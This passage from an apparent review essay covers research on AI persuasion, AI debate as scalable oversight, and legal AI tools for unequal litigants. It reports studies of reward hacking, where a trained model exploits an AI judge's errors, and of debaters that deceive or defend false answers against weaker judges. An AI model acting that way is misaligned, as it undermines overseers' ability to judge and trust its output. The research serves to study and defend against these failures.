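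In the same study, telling the AI to be brief halved the length of the conversations and cut the number of claims by about a third, without a credible loss of effect. This need not contradict the importance of volume, since the cut was much smaller than the reduction from 37 claims to 12, and the first few good facts may produce most of the effect. Telling some people that the AI would try to persuade them also made no detectable difference. Judges always know that advocates are partisan, but this result suggests that knowing it may not be enough to make people discount what they hear.

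### What would change if both sides had AI

In all these AI experiments, the persuader spoke to the listener with no opponent present. When an AI system beat a champion debater, the two had talked to different people, and neither had answered the other. The experiments show that AI systems are more persuasive than human experts in this setting, but they don't show how often a false case would beat a true one in a direct debate.

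The policy issues also had no agreed right answer, so Hackenburg and colleagues could not measure the merit advantage. Their introduction cites separate studies in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and to reject them. A persuader that can move people in either direction when unopposed may still lose to an equally able opponent whose position is supported by the facts.

The contest formula illustrates the difference between the two questions. In the earlier example with a merit advantage of 4, a fourfold advantage in effort for the wrong side cut the right side's chance of winning from 80 per cent to 50. If that effort advantage came from an AI system, giving the right side the same system would restore the 80 per cent. An AI system arguing for the wrong side can therefore beat an unaided human by a wide margin even when the right side would usually win with equal help.

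But the merit advantage itself might change when both sides use AI. It could rise, because a capable opponent can point out falsehoods that listeners miss. An AI system that makes 37 claims in six or seven messages makes nearly six per message. A debater who replies in 54 words can answer perhaps one or two of them, while another AI system could answer all six. The merit advantage could also fall, because the judge would have twice as much to read and two confident accounts of every disputed fact. If it fell far enough, the judge would often get the answer wrong despite perfect parity.

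Some evidence favours the more hopeful possibility. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after consulting a single AI adviser.

Equal access to AI might not create parity. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. If a model argues well for landlords but refuses to help tenants with a certain defence, the two sides are unequal even though both can use it for the same price.

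There seems to be no published experiment that gives AI help to one side and then to both, and compares the judges' decisions with a known right answer. A simple experiment could reuse the stabbing case, with a fixed set of facts and a verdict that follows from them. Pairs of human advocates would argue it with no AI help, with help for only the correct side, with help for only the incorrect side, and with help for both. If accuracy with help on both sides matched accuracy with none, the damage from one-sided help would come from the mismatch. If accuracy stayed low when both sides had help, AI would be harming the judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, and equal access wouldn't fix that.

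## Experiments with AI debaters of equal and unequal strength

In the persuasion experiments, nobody argued against the AI system. AI debate adds an opponent, usually a second copy of the same model. The two copies have the same skill and evidence, so they are close to parity. Researchers mainly study the gap between the debaters and a judge who knows less or reasons less well.

Most of the experiments tested debate only between equals. A few also pitted different models against each other, and some found that two copies of the same model can be less evenly matched than they seem.

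### Equal debaters and a judge who can't see the evidence

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), introduced the classic test, in which two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge can't see the story and has to choose an answer based on the debaters' arguments and quotations. Debates between skilled people helped the judges, but debates between GPT-4 models didn't. The sides were roughly equal in both cases, so parity alone was evidently not enough to help the judges.

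Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. The two debaters wrote simultaneously, each producing three arguments of up to 150 words, and software marked whether their quotations appeared in the story. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them draft each argument 16 times and kept the draft that another model rated most convincing. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

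| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, the AI judges became more accurate, but making a lone consultant more persuasive made the judges less accurate. An equally able opponent therefore made extra persuasive skill helpful rather than harmful to the judges' accuracy.

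The researchers also read the debates that human judges got wrong. Most often, the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations. That debater was as skilled as its opponent but not skilled enough to make its case well.

AI judges were also less accurate when the debaters could argue but not use verified quotations, because the debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Khan and colleagues point out that it could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

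In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from telling the judge what was in the story.

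### What happens when the stronger debater is wrong

Khan and colleagues also made different debaters argue against each other, which researchers call *cross-play*. They ran a tournament with 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of drafting and revision. To compare them they used *Elo ratings*, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, debater 1 should win with probability

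1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater should win half of its debates against an equally rated opponent, 64 per cent against one rated 100 points lower, and 91 per cent against one rated 400 points lower.

The researchers then rated each debater separately for debates in which it argued for the correct answer and debates in which it argued for the wrong one. Models had higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer, and the difference, which the researchers call the correct answer's advantage, was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

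This difference is the merit advantage measured on another scale. If the advantage is *A* points, setting *m* to 10^(*A*/400) turns Elo's formula into the contest formula from the economic models. The AI judge's 76 per cent accuracy corresponds to an *m* of about 3.1, or an advantage of 196 points.

The next table uses the formula to extend that result to unequal debaters, assuming for now that both debaters have the same 196-point advantage when they are right. Only the first row is based on a measurement.

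| Stronger debater's lead | Accuracy when the stronger debater is right | Accuracy when the stronger debater is wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 100 points | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| 200 points | 91% | 49% | 70% |
| 400 points | 97% | 24% | 60% |

Average accuracy falls slowly because the stronger debater also wins more of the debates in which it is right. But accuracy falls much faster when the stronger debater is wrong, and those cases most worry someone supervising a powerful AI system.

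Khan and colleagues found that the advantage varies between debaters, so the table is too simple. Suppose each debater's overall rating is midway between its rating with the correct answer and its rating with the wrong answer. A weaker debater with the correct answer is then more likely to win than lose if the average of the two debaters' advantages is larger than the gap between their overall ratings.

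Under the same assumption, a debater's rating with the wrong answer rises point for point with its overall rating and falls by half of any growth in its advantage from arguing for the right answer. So if a debater improves by 100 points overall, it becomes harder to beat when it is wrong unless that advantage grows by at least 200 points.

When both debaters improve together, the first effect cancels out, and any growth in the advantage makes the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues studied this situation. They measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model and found that persuasive debaters help the judge. Their result doesn't imply that the judge would also become more accurate if only one debater improved.

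In a smaller tournament, Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters, each of which made one opening argument per debate. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. It seemed to grow slightly when the judge couldn't see the source text, but showed no clear trend when the judge could see everything. If the advantage doesn't grow at all, debaters that become more skilled improve as much at arguing for wrong answers as for correct ones.

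The debaters' ratings were closer on questions where the judge had all the information. A judge who can work directly on the question depends less on the advocates, which fits the finding that experienced lawyers had little extra success in prominent Supreme Court cases. Kenton and colleagues also noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than expected from its abilities, and they suspect the judges preferred arguments from related models. If so, two equally able debaters from different companies might not have equal chances of winning.

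### Two copies can still be unequal

When two copies of a model have to defend opposite answers, usually only one defends the answer the model would have given by itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this matters, using moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They counted a model as believing a position if it kept choosing that position when they repeated and reworded the question, and they used 145 questions on which all the models were consistent.

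Four models debated each other in every pairing: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them. All four debaters had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

This inequality favours the correct answer when the model believes it, which may explain part of that answer's advantage in the 2024 experiments. Kenton and colleagues found that their debater would have chosen the correct answer on 88 per cent of the questions with a source text but only 71 per cent of those with images. On the remaining questions, the copy defending the correct answer argued against its own belief.

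The advantage could also shrink if a model became more willing to deceive. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters, whose training had encouraged honesty, often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. A model that rarely conceded might defend falsehoods much better.

The judge's own opinions may explain some of what Carro and colleagues found. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position in 84.5 per cent of its repeated verdicts on a question, whoever was arguing. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, debaters would seem more persuasive when defending what they believed, even if their arguments were no better.

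Models seemed to write better arguments against their beliefs than for them. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model without knowing what the model believed. It usually judged that the argument against the model's belief was clearer and more relevant and contained more evidence. This recalls the stabbing experiment, in which students with the weaker case did more research. The result also means that two sides can write equally good arguments and still have unequal chances of winning.

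Speaking order is another source of inequality. In some debates, one side spoke first in each round and the other replied. The second speaker could answer everything its opponent had said, and its own final argument went unanswered. In five of the six pairings of models, the judge favoured the second speaker far more than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against the weakest, perhaps because o3 won so often from either position.

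In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debates in which the two sides took turns with debates in which both wrote at once, and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. This seemed to show that speaking order does not matter, but order could decide many debates without changing average accuracy enough for an experiment to detect. Suppose the merit advantage is 4, speaking second doubles a debater's persuasive effort, and the correct side speaks second half the time. The second speaker then wins 61 per cent of debates, yet average accuracy falls only from 80 to 78 per cent.

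Having both sides write at once, as Irving and colleagues had suggested, avoids the problem.

### Equal debaters, different judges

Even when the debaters are equal, a debate can help one judge and mislead another. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Judges chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again.

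Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. It fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy, a change small enough to be chance. The study divided its 507 human judges among five conditions, and the percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

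The debate group also started below 50 per cent, so its members would probably have improved even by guessing again. That explanation is less likely because, in another condition, people who read a debate before discussing it in a group started near the level of guessing and still improved, from 52 to 63 per cent. However, this rise wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

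The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that might be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Many of these judges could already answer the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could help them little and could lead them to switch to wrong answers.

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when debate helps. In their version, one copy of a model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy critiqued the solution but was free to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairings of a debater model with a judge, and scored each judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

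| Debater and judge | Change in the judge's score compared with consultancy |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

The critic and the solver were equally able in every pairing, so parity can't explain why debate helped in only some of them. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the three pairings where debate helped, and about as good as the judge in the other two. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the critic needs to know something the judge doesn't, a condition closer to sufficient knowledge than to equal ability.

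The judge also has to check what the critic says. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The critic's presence seems to have made the judge do less work, whereas in Fluet and Lanzi's model cross-examination could make the two opposing parties search less for evidence.

### Training two debaters together

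In these experiments, researchers mostly gave instructions to models that were already trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead used debate to train a model. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that an AI judge approves of. Such a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of giving better answers, which is called *reward hacking*.

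In this study, a model solved hard mathematics problems and a weaker model judged its solutions. When the model trained without an opponent, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. In the debate version, the same model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. As critic, it earned a larger reward when the judge rejected the solution. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 77.3 per cent when the model was trained with the correct answers.

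The two roles were unequal even though the same model played both. In early trials, the critic's messages grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

They also tested whether letting the solver answer the critic helped. With the ordinary judge, they found no benefit from this rebuttal in early trials. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was more reliable with a critic than without one, and more reliable still when the solver could reply. The final accuracy of the solutions followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

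Without a rebuttal, the critic has the last word, and a judge who can't check the mathematics has little protection against a false criticism. The result resembles Fluet and Lanzi's finding that letting a witness's own lawyer ask further questions repairs much of the damage from cross-examination. It also suggests that an equal chance to reply matters more when the judge is weak.

Elasky and colleagues found little value in rebuttals. In the pairings where debate helped, removing rebuttals left between 94 and 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged. The judges in those pairings usually checked the solutions themselves, so this agrees with the result for the ordinary judge. But rebuttals didn't make debate help in the two weaker pairings either. One possible reason is that these debaters weren't trained on the judge's verdicts, unlike those of Kenton and colleagues.

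In one early trial, Kenton and colleagues trained the solver against a critic that never learned, so the mismatch between them could grow as the solver improved. This worked no better than training without a critic, and they conclude that the critic has to improve alongside the solver. If so, continuing parity is important for training, but they give few details, and the fixed critic may have differed from the usual one in other ways.

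### A large gap between the debaters

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the gap in ability between two AI debaters and reports how often the judge finds the right answer at each gap. The central question about parity is therefore largely untested for AI debate. The tournaments came closest, but their organisers used the unequal debates to calculate ratings and measured accuracy mainly in debates between equals.

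Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that compared four ways for a weaker supervisor to oversee a stronger AI system, including debate. Debate worked best for a given Elo gap between the two, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. Because the study measured the gap between supervisor and system, it provides little evidence about two unequal debaters in front of the same judge.

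The 2025 tournament by Carro and colleagues gives a rough idea of how unequal well-known models can be. In debates where both sides wrote at once, o3 had a rating of about 111 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 13. In the earlier table, a lead of that size lowers accuracy by only two points on average, but by 12 when the stronger debater is wrong.

The real effect could be larger, because the ratings come from debates on contested questions, where the judge usually sided with the same position no matter who defended it. When two debaters swap sides under these conditions, each wins once, so their ratings end up closer than their skill levels. Debates of about 1,200 words also leave little room for the long arguments with hidden flaws that theorists worry about.

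Khan's and Kenton's tournaments already contain some of the missing evidence. Each debate had a known right answer and two debaters with known ratings, so the researchers could sort the results by the gap in ratings and by which debater was right. But the models are now old, so someone would need to repeat the test with current ones. In a demanding version, a stronger model trained to defend falsehoods would argue for the wrong answer, and a weaker model trained only against its equals would argue for the right one.

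## Whether AI tools narrow or widen the gap between legal opponents

AI models like the ones in these debate experiments also help real lawyers and litigants prepare their cases. Some people expect them to give the weaker side a competent assistant for almost nothing. Others expect the stronger side to gain more, because it can buy better models, supply them with private data and pay lawyers to direct and check them.

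*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) illustrates the hopeful view, that AI tools narrow the gap, with a passenger called Joe whose airline cancelled his flight and won't refund his $50 ticket. A lawyer's advice would cost Joe $500, while the airline already has a lawyer on retainer and pays only $10 more per case. Joe has little reason to sue, so the airline can offer him very little. With an AI adviser that costs $10, suing is worthwhile if he has more than a one-in-five chance of getting his $50 back, and the airline has to make a better offer.

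This example assumes that the airline's costs stay the same. In the contest formula, the two sides' efforts depend on the ratio of their costs, which the $10 adviser cuts from 50:1 to 1:1. If AI instead cut both sides' costs by 90 per cent, Joe would pay $50 and the airline $1, and the ratio would still be 50:1. A tool that everyone can buy narrows the gap only if it saves the weaker side a larger share of its costs than the stronger side, or lets someone fight who otherwise couldn't afford to.

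Joe also pays for the adviser's mistakes. Amir and colleagues point out that courts have penalised people without lawyers for errors that an AI tool introduced. A 5 per cent chance of a $1,000 penalty would cost Joe $50 on average, as much as the ticket. Amir and colleagues propose liability insurance, which would spread the cost of these mistakes across all of a tool's users.

Equal access to a tool is different from equal benefit. Joe and the airline have equal access if both can use the same model on the same terms, but they benefit equally only if the model improves their cases by the same amount.

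### Law students with the same tool

Controlled trials are a good way to study who benefits most from AI, because researchers can give everyone the same tool. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) describes an early experiment in which law students took exams with and without GPT-4. It helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. JD Journal's *AI Boosts Performance for Low-Achieving Law Students, But Hinders Top Performers* (2023) reports that weaker students' scores rose by 45 per cent with AI, while top students' scores fell by 20 per cent.

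That experiment had known weaknesses in how it measured this difference. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) followed it with a randomised trial in the summer of 2023. After several hours of training in using GPT-4, sixty law students each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, two with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

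Part of any grade is luck, so a student who does badly on one task will often do better on the next, with or without AI. Choi and colleagues therefore measured how well a student's grade on one task predicted the grade on another, with and without GPT-4. The last column of the table uses their figures to estimate how far apart two students would be on each task if their grades on another task differed by one grade point.

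| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (four-point scale) | Change in time taken | Expected gap between the two students, without and with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a complaint | +0.17 | −24% | 0.66 and 0.16 |
| Drafting a contract | +0.24 | −32% | 0.56 and 0.19 |
| Writing part of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21% | 0.01 and 0.06 |
| Writing a memo to a client | −0.07 | −12% | 0.29 and 0.25 |

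Only the improvement in contract grades was statistically significant. But GPT-4 narrowed the gap between strong and weak students by about three-quarters on the complaint and two-thirds on the contract. It saved about as much time for students who normally worked fast as for those who normally worked slowly.

Students began both of those tasks with part of the lawyer's work already done, since they received the legal elements of each claim for the complaint and the main terms for the contract. The memo came closest to legal argument, because students had to apply four past cases to a client's problem. GPT-4 didn't raise their grades on the memo or narrow the gap.

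Newer models help more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), each of 127 students did two tasks with each tool and two with neither. Both tools significantly improved work quality, and productivity rose by 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the quality of lower-skilled students' work still improved disproportionately with o1-preview.

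AI may also teach weaker advocates skills they can use without it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a more recent study by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues, including Schwarcz. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that it was a randomised trial with about 100 students, and that AI improved their overall performance by nearly 60 per cent. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early on did better later, even after the researchers took it away. That could matter in a courtroom, where an advocate often has to answer without consulting a tool.

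Even the weakest users in these trials were law students with a clearly defined assignment and no opponent. The results are fairly good evidence that AI narrows the gap between a mediocre lawyer and a good one on some written work. They are weaker evidence that it helps with bargaining, which probably explains part of the advantage Philadelphia's public defenders had, and weaker still that it helps a tenant who has never read a statute.

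### People without lawyers

AI systems can answer legal questions very well when an expert writes the question. In a study reported by Stanford University (2026), law professors wrote 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, then rated answers without knowing whether AI or a colleague had written them. The AI systems did about as well as the best human instructor.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that standard tests of legal AI can't show how well it helps people without lawyers, because an expert has already picked out the relevant facts and worked out which legal question they raise. They estimate from earlier research that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one person who has no lawyer to do this work.

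Lou and Shin cite an experiment with a mock online court, in which people without legal training reported the relevant details of a dispute less effectively than lawyers did. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions. AI models may not make up for what laypeople leave out. In another study they cite, models given incomplete instructions silently filled in the missing details and answered 41 per cent of the time.

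A better model could widen the gap even if both sides use it and pay the same price. Suppose, as an invented example, that a landlord's lawyer gives a model 95 per cent of the relevant facts, a tenant gives it 50 per cent, and the model makes good use of 60 per cent of what it receives. The lawyer then gets 57 per cent of the possible benefit and the tenant gets 30 per cent, a gap of 27 points. If a new model makes good use of 90 per cent, the lawyer gets 85.5 per cent and the tenant gets 45 per cent, so the gap grows to 40.5 points.

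However, the lawyer still gets 1.9 times as much benefit as the tenant, and in the contest formula only the ratio matters. For progress in AI to hurt the tenant's chances in this example, it would have to help the lawyer proportionally more. Lou and Shin give one reason it might, citing research which found that training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked the necessary information. That would hurt the tenant more than the lawyer, because she leaves out more facts and is less likely to notice a wrong answer.

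Lou and Shin's experiment is too small to settle this, as they acknowledge. They took 100 multiple-choice law exam questions and added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models, already dated by 2026, were generally less accurate on the altered questions. But those questions still contained every relevant fact, so the experiment didn't test the effect of missing facts, which is the tenant's most serious problem.

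The models in the experiment also couldn't ask questions. Lawyers learn a client's story largely by asking questions, and a chatbot can do that too. If developers trained models to ask what date the landlord gave notice instead of guessing, a better model could help the tenant more than the lawyer, who already knows what to mention. A fair test would let people without lawyers describe a dispute in their own words and have the model question them.

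Regulators don't necessarily require developers to run such tests. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, note that the European Union's AI Act treats tools for judges as high-risk, which makes risk assessment mandatory before they go on the market. Tools that citizens use for legal advice aren't in that category.

AI can also help a party who doesn't use it. If a person who is sued over a debt never responds, a court may give the creditor a *default judgment* without hearing any opposing argument. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant for people reviewing such cases. The assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate, and the study may be the first to show substantial gains in both on a legal task. A careful reviewer can partly replace the missing opponent, but can't supply evidence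 that only the debtor has, such as a receipt.

### Public defenders

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 American public defence professionals, which continued into March 2026 for an updated version of the paper. Ten had not used AI for work, but 16 were eager to use it to sort through evidence. One had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Another said prosecutors handed over 12 hours of video, of which perhaps ten hours had nothing to do with the crime.

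Cost was one obstacle. A private lawyer who takes public defence cases couldn't afford Westlaw, a standard legal database, let alone an AI service. A defender at a public agency said the county had to approve every purchase. Some offices allow AI tools only from established legal publishers. All the interviewees worried about confidentiality, and more than half found current tools unhelpful or unreliable.

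Two interviewees said that prosecutors hand over some sensitive evidence, such as unredacted bank records, only if the defence agrees not to put it into an AI system. Under such an agreement, the defence can't even use AI to transcribe a recording. Prosecutors may have good reasons, since a leak could expose an informant. But if they can run the same material through their own AI tools, the agreement creates an inequality that a bigger defence budget wouldn't remove.

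A restriction on using AI looks more like the rule in *Dombo*, which stopped one side's witness from testifying, than like Steel and Morris's lack of money. By analogy with these European cases, a defendant might have a stronger equality-of-arms complaint about the restriction than about being unable to afford the prosecutor's software.

Even free tools wouldn't guarantee an adequate defence. Cheong and colleagues cite reports of Louisiana public defenders with as many as 1,000 clients. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that leaves two hours for each client. If AI cut the time for every task by a quarter, a defender could do in two hours what used to take two hours and 40 minutes. That would help, but a murder defence can take hundreds of hours.

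Checking the output takes time too. Cheong and colleagues estimate that checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, but confirming that AI has correctly flagged the events in 200 hours of video takes much longer. A large law firm can assign junior lawyers to do this, while a defender with 1,000 clients has to choose between trusting the tool and not using it. The same software at the same price may therefore help the better-staffed side more.

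Access to AI tools could also become less equal. Legal data for training models is scarce, so AI start-ups have reason to work with large law firms that have plenty of it. Cheong and colleagues warn that dependence on expensive commercial services could leave public defenders further behind. They recommend openly available models that defenders could run on their own computers, which would keep confidential evidence in the office and avoid subscription fees. Defenders' offices would still need suitable hardware and technical staff.

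These interviews are more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring the gap. Few of the people the researchers contacted agreed to take part. Of the 17 who did, six were law professors and none was a prosecutor.

### Evidence that only the developer holds

AI tools give limited help to a party whose opponent controls the evidence, and disputes about AI systems often have this problem. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), people who challenge an AI system need information from inside it to show why they need access, but its owner doesn't have to share that information until they have shown this.

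Cen and colleagues' clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a 2015 California case, the court reasoned that the defence had a weaker claim to need the code because it had shown a good understanding of the program's method from patents and published articles. Much of the evidence that the program was reliable came from its developer, who had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

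A New Jersey court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code in 2021, after the defence pointed to FST, a similar program whose code an earlier court order had made public. An audit of FST had found that it excluded some DNA data, which its documentation didn't reveal and which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. The defence needed evidence from inside one program to gain access to another. The 21 refusals meant that those defendants couldn't check TrueAllele's code for themselves, but they don't show that the program was wrong in any of those cases.

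Cen and colleagues identify seven sources of inequality in disputes about AI. Four are things a party may need to examine: the model, its training data, the developer's internal documents and the logs of how people have used the system. The other three are the expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure needed to examine them.

Even a rich party can lack these means. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI gave it and other newspapers two virtual computers for searching the training data. The *Times* spent more than 150 hours searching before it lost the stored results from one of the computers. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the system.

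Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to help courts decide what access to order. Suppose a publisher claims that a developer copied its articles to train a model, and the developer says the model's similar wording is a coincidence. The court first asks whether the publisher could already prove its claim, or would fail even with all the access the developer has. If either is true, the court refuses the request for access.

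The court then calculates the ratio of the requested access's benefit to its risk. The benefit is what the publisher would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is what the developer might lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is. The court compares this ratio with the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim, which here is the ability to query the relevant models. The figures below are invented.

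| Type of access | Benefit | Risk | Benefit divided by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the models (the minimum) | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10 |
| Searching the training data | $3 million | $150,000 | 20 |
| Obtaining a copy of the model | $100 million | $50 million | 2 |

With these figures, the publisher could search the training data but couldn't have a copy of the model. In the last step, the developer may offer a safer alternative if it serves the publisher's purpose equally well and has at least as good a ratio. A developer that objects to any access could instead let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from its refusal.

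The calculation is less objective than it looks, because the developer knows most about the risk and has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. The first step also requires a judge to guess whether evidence the publisher hasn't seen would prove its claim, which brings back part of the trap the test is meant to remove.

A court can avoid some of this guesswork by drawing an unfavourable conclusion from a party's silence, as in the earlier example, where a judge took a haulage company's silence about a speed record as a sign that its lorry had been going fast. A developer that still has the model can usually test it, so its refusal to share the results is informative. A court can infer much less from silence once the evidence has gone. In one Canadian visa case, the immigration department had deleted the relevant spreadsheets daily, so a court would have needed a rule requiring the department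 to keep them before the dispute began.

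## What happens when arguments become cheap to produce

When one litigant uses an AI system to write more, the other side has more to answer. If claims take much less work to make than to answer, a party can gain by making more of them than the opponent or the judge can examine.

### How flooding works

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side files 100 weak claims. The opponent has ten hours and needs 30 minutes to rebut each claim, so 80 go unanswered. Even if the judge wrongly accepts an unanswered claim only 1 per cent of the time, the chance of accepting at least one of the 80 is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 per cent.

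The result depends heavily on the judge's error rate. The chance of at least one error in 80 claims is 8 per cent if the judge errs 0.1 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent if the judge errs 5 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If all 80 claims rest on the same legal mistake, a judge who recognises it in one claim will recognise it in the others, so 80 claims are hardly more likely to mislead the judge than one.

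A limit of 20 claims removes the backlog because the opponent can then answer every one. Giving the opponent twice as much time helps much less. Sixty claims would still go unanswered, the chance of an error would still be 45 per cent, and the other side could cancel the benefit by filing more. This problem can arise even when both sides have equal skill and equal budgets, because making a claim takes less effort than answering it, as in the contest model. Unlike the obfuscated arguments in AI debate, none of these claims would be hard to refute if the opponent had time.

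Flooding can also hurt the party that does it. If one of the 100 claims is good and the judge has time to read only 20 of them, picked more or less at random, the judge will miss the good one 80 per cent of the time.

Lawyers were flooding opponents with documents long before AI. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties hand over relevant documents, a company that has to produce ten damaging letters can bury them in 100,000 pages. At a minute a page, reading them all takes nearly 1,700 hours. This tactic favours a party with a lot of documents, usually the richer one, and AI may make it less effective by helping the other side search them. But AI also lets someone with no archive and no money generate hundreds of pages in an afternoon.

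### Self-represented plaintiffs in American federal courts

American federal courts have good records of what happened after AI made legal drafting cheap. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases and 46 million docket entries. A docket is the court's running list of events in a case, including each side's filings and the judge's orders. The "before" figures in the table are averages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

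| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented share of cases | about 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) |
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Docket entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Docket entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (spring 2025) |
| Self-represented cases that ended in dismissal by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Self-represented cases that settled | 20% | 23% |
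| Self-represented cases lost outright | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented cases won outright | under 1% | under 1% |

The increase came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 19,700 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly.

By the second quarter of 2025, docket entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases had risen by 158 per cent per court. Most of this rise came from an increase in the number of cases. Entries per case rose by 38 per cent, which implies that each court had about 87 per cent more cases. The rise per case doesn't show that plaintiffs were overwhelming anyone with filings, because the entries include the opponent's replies and the judge's orders.

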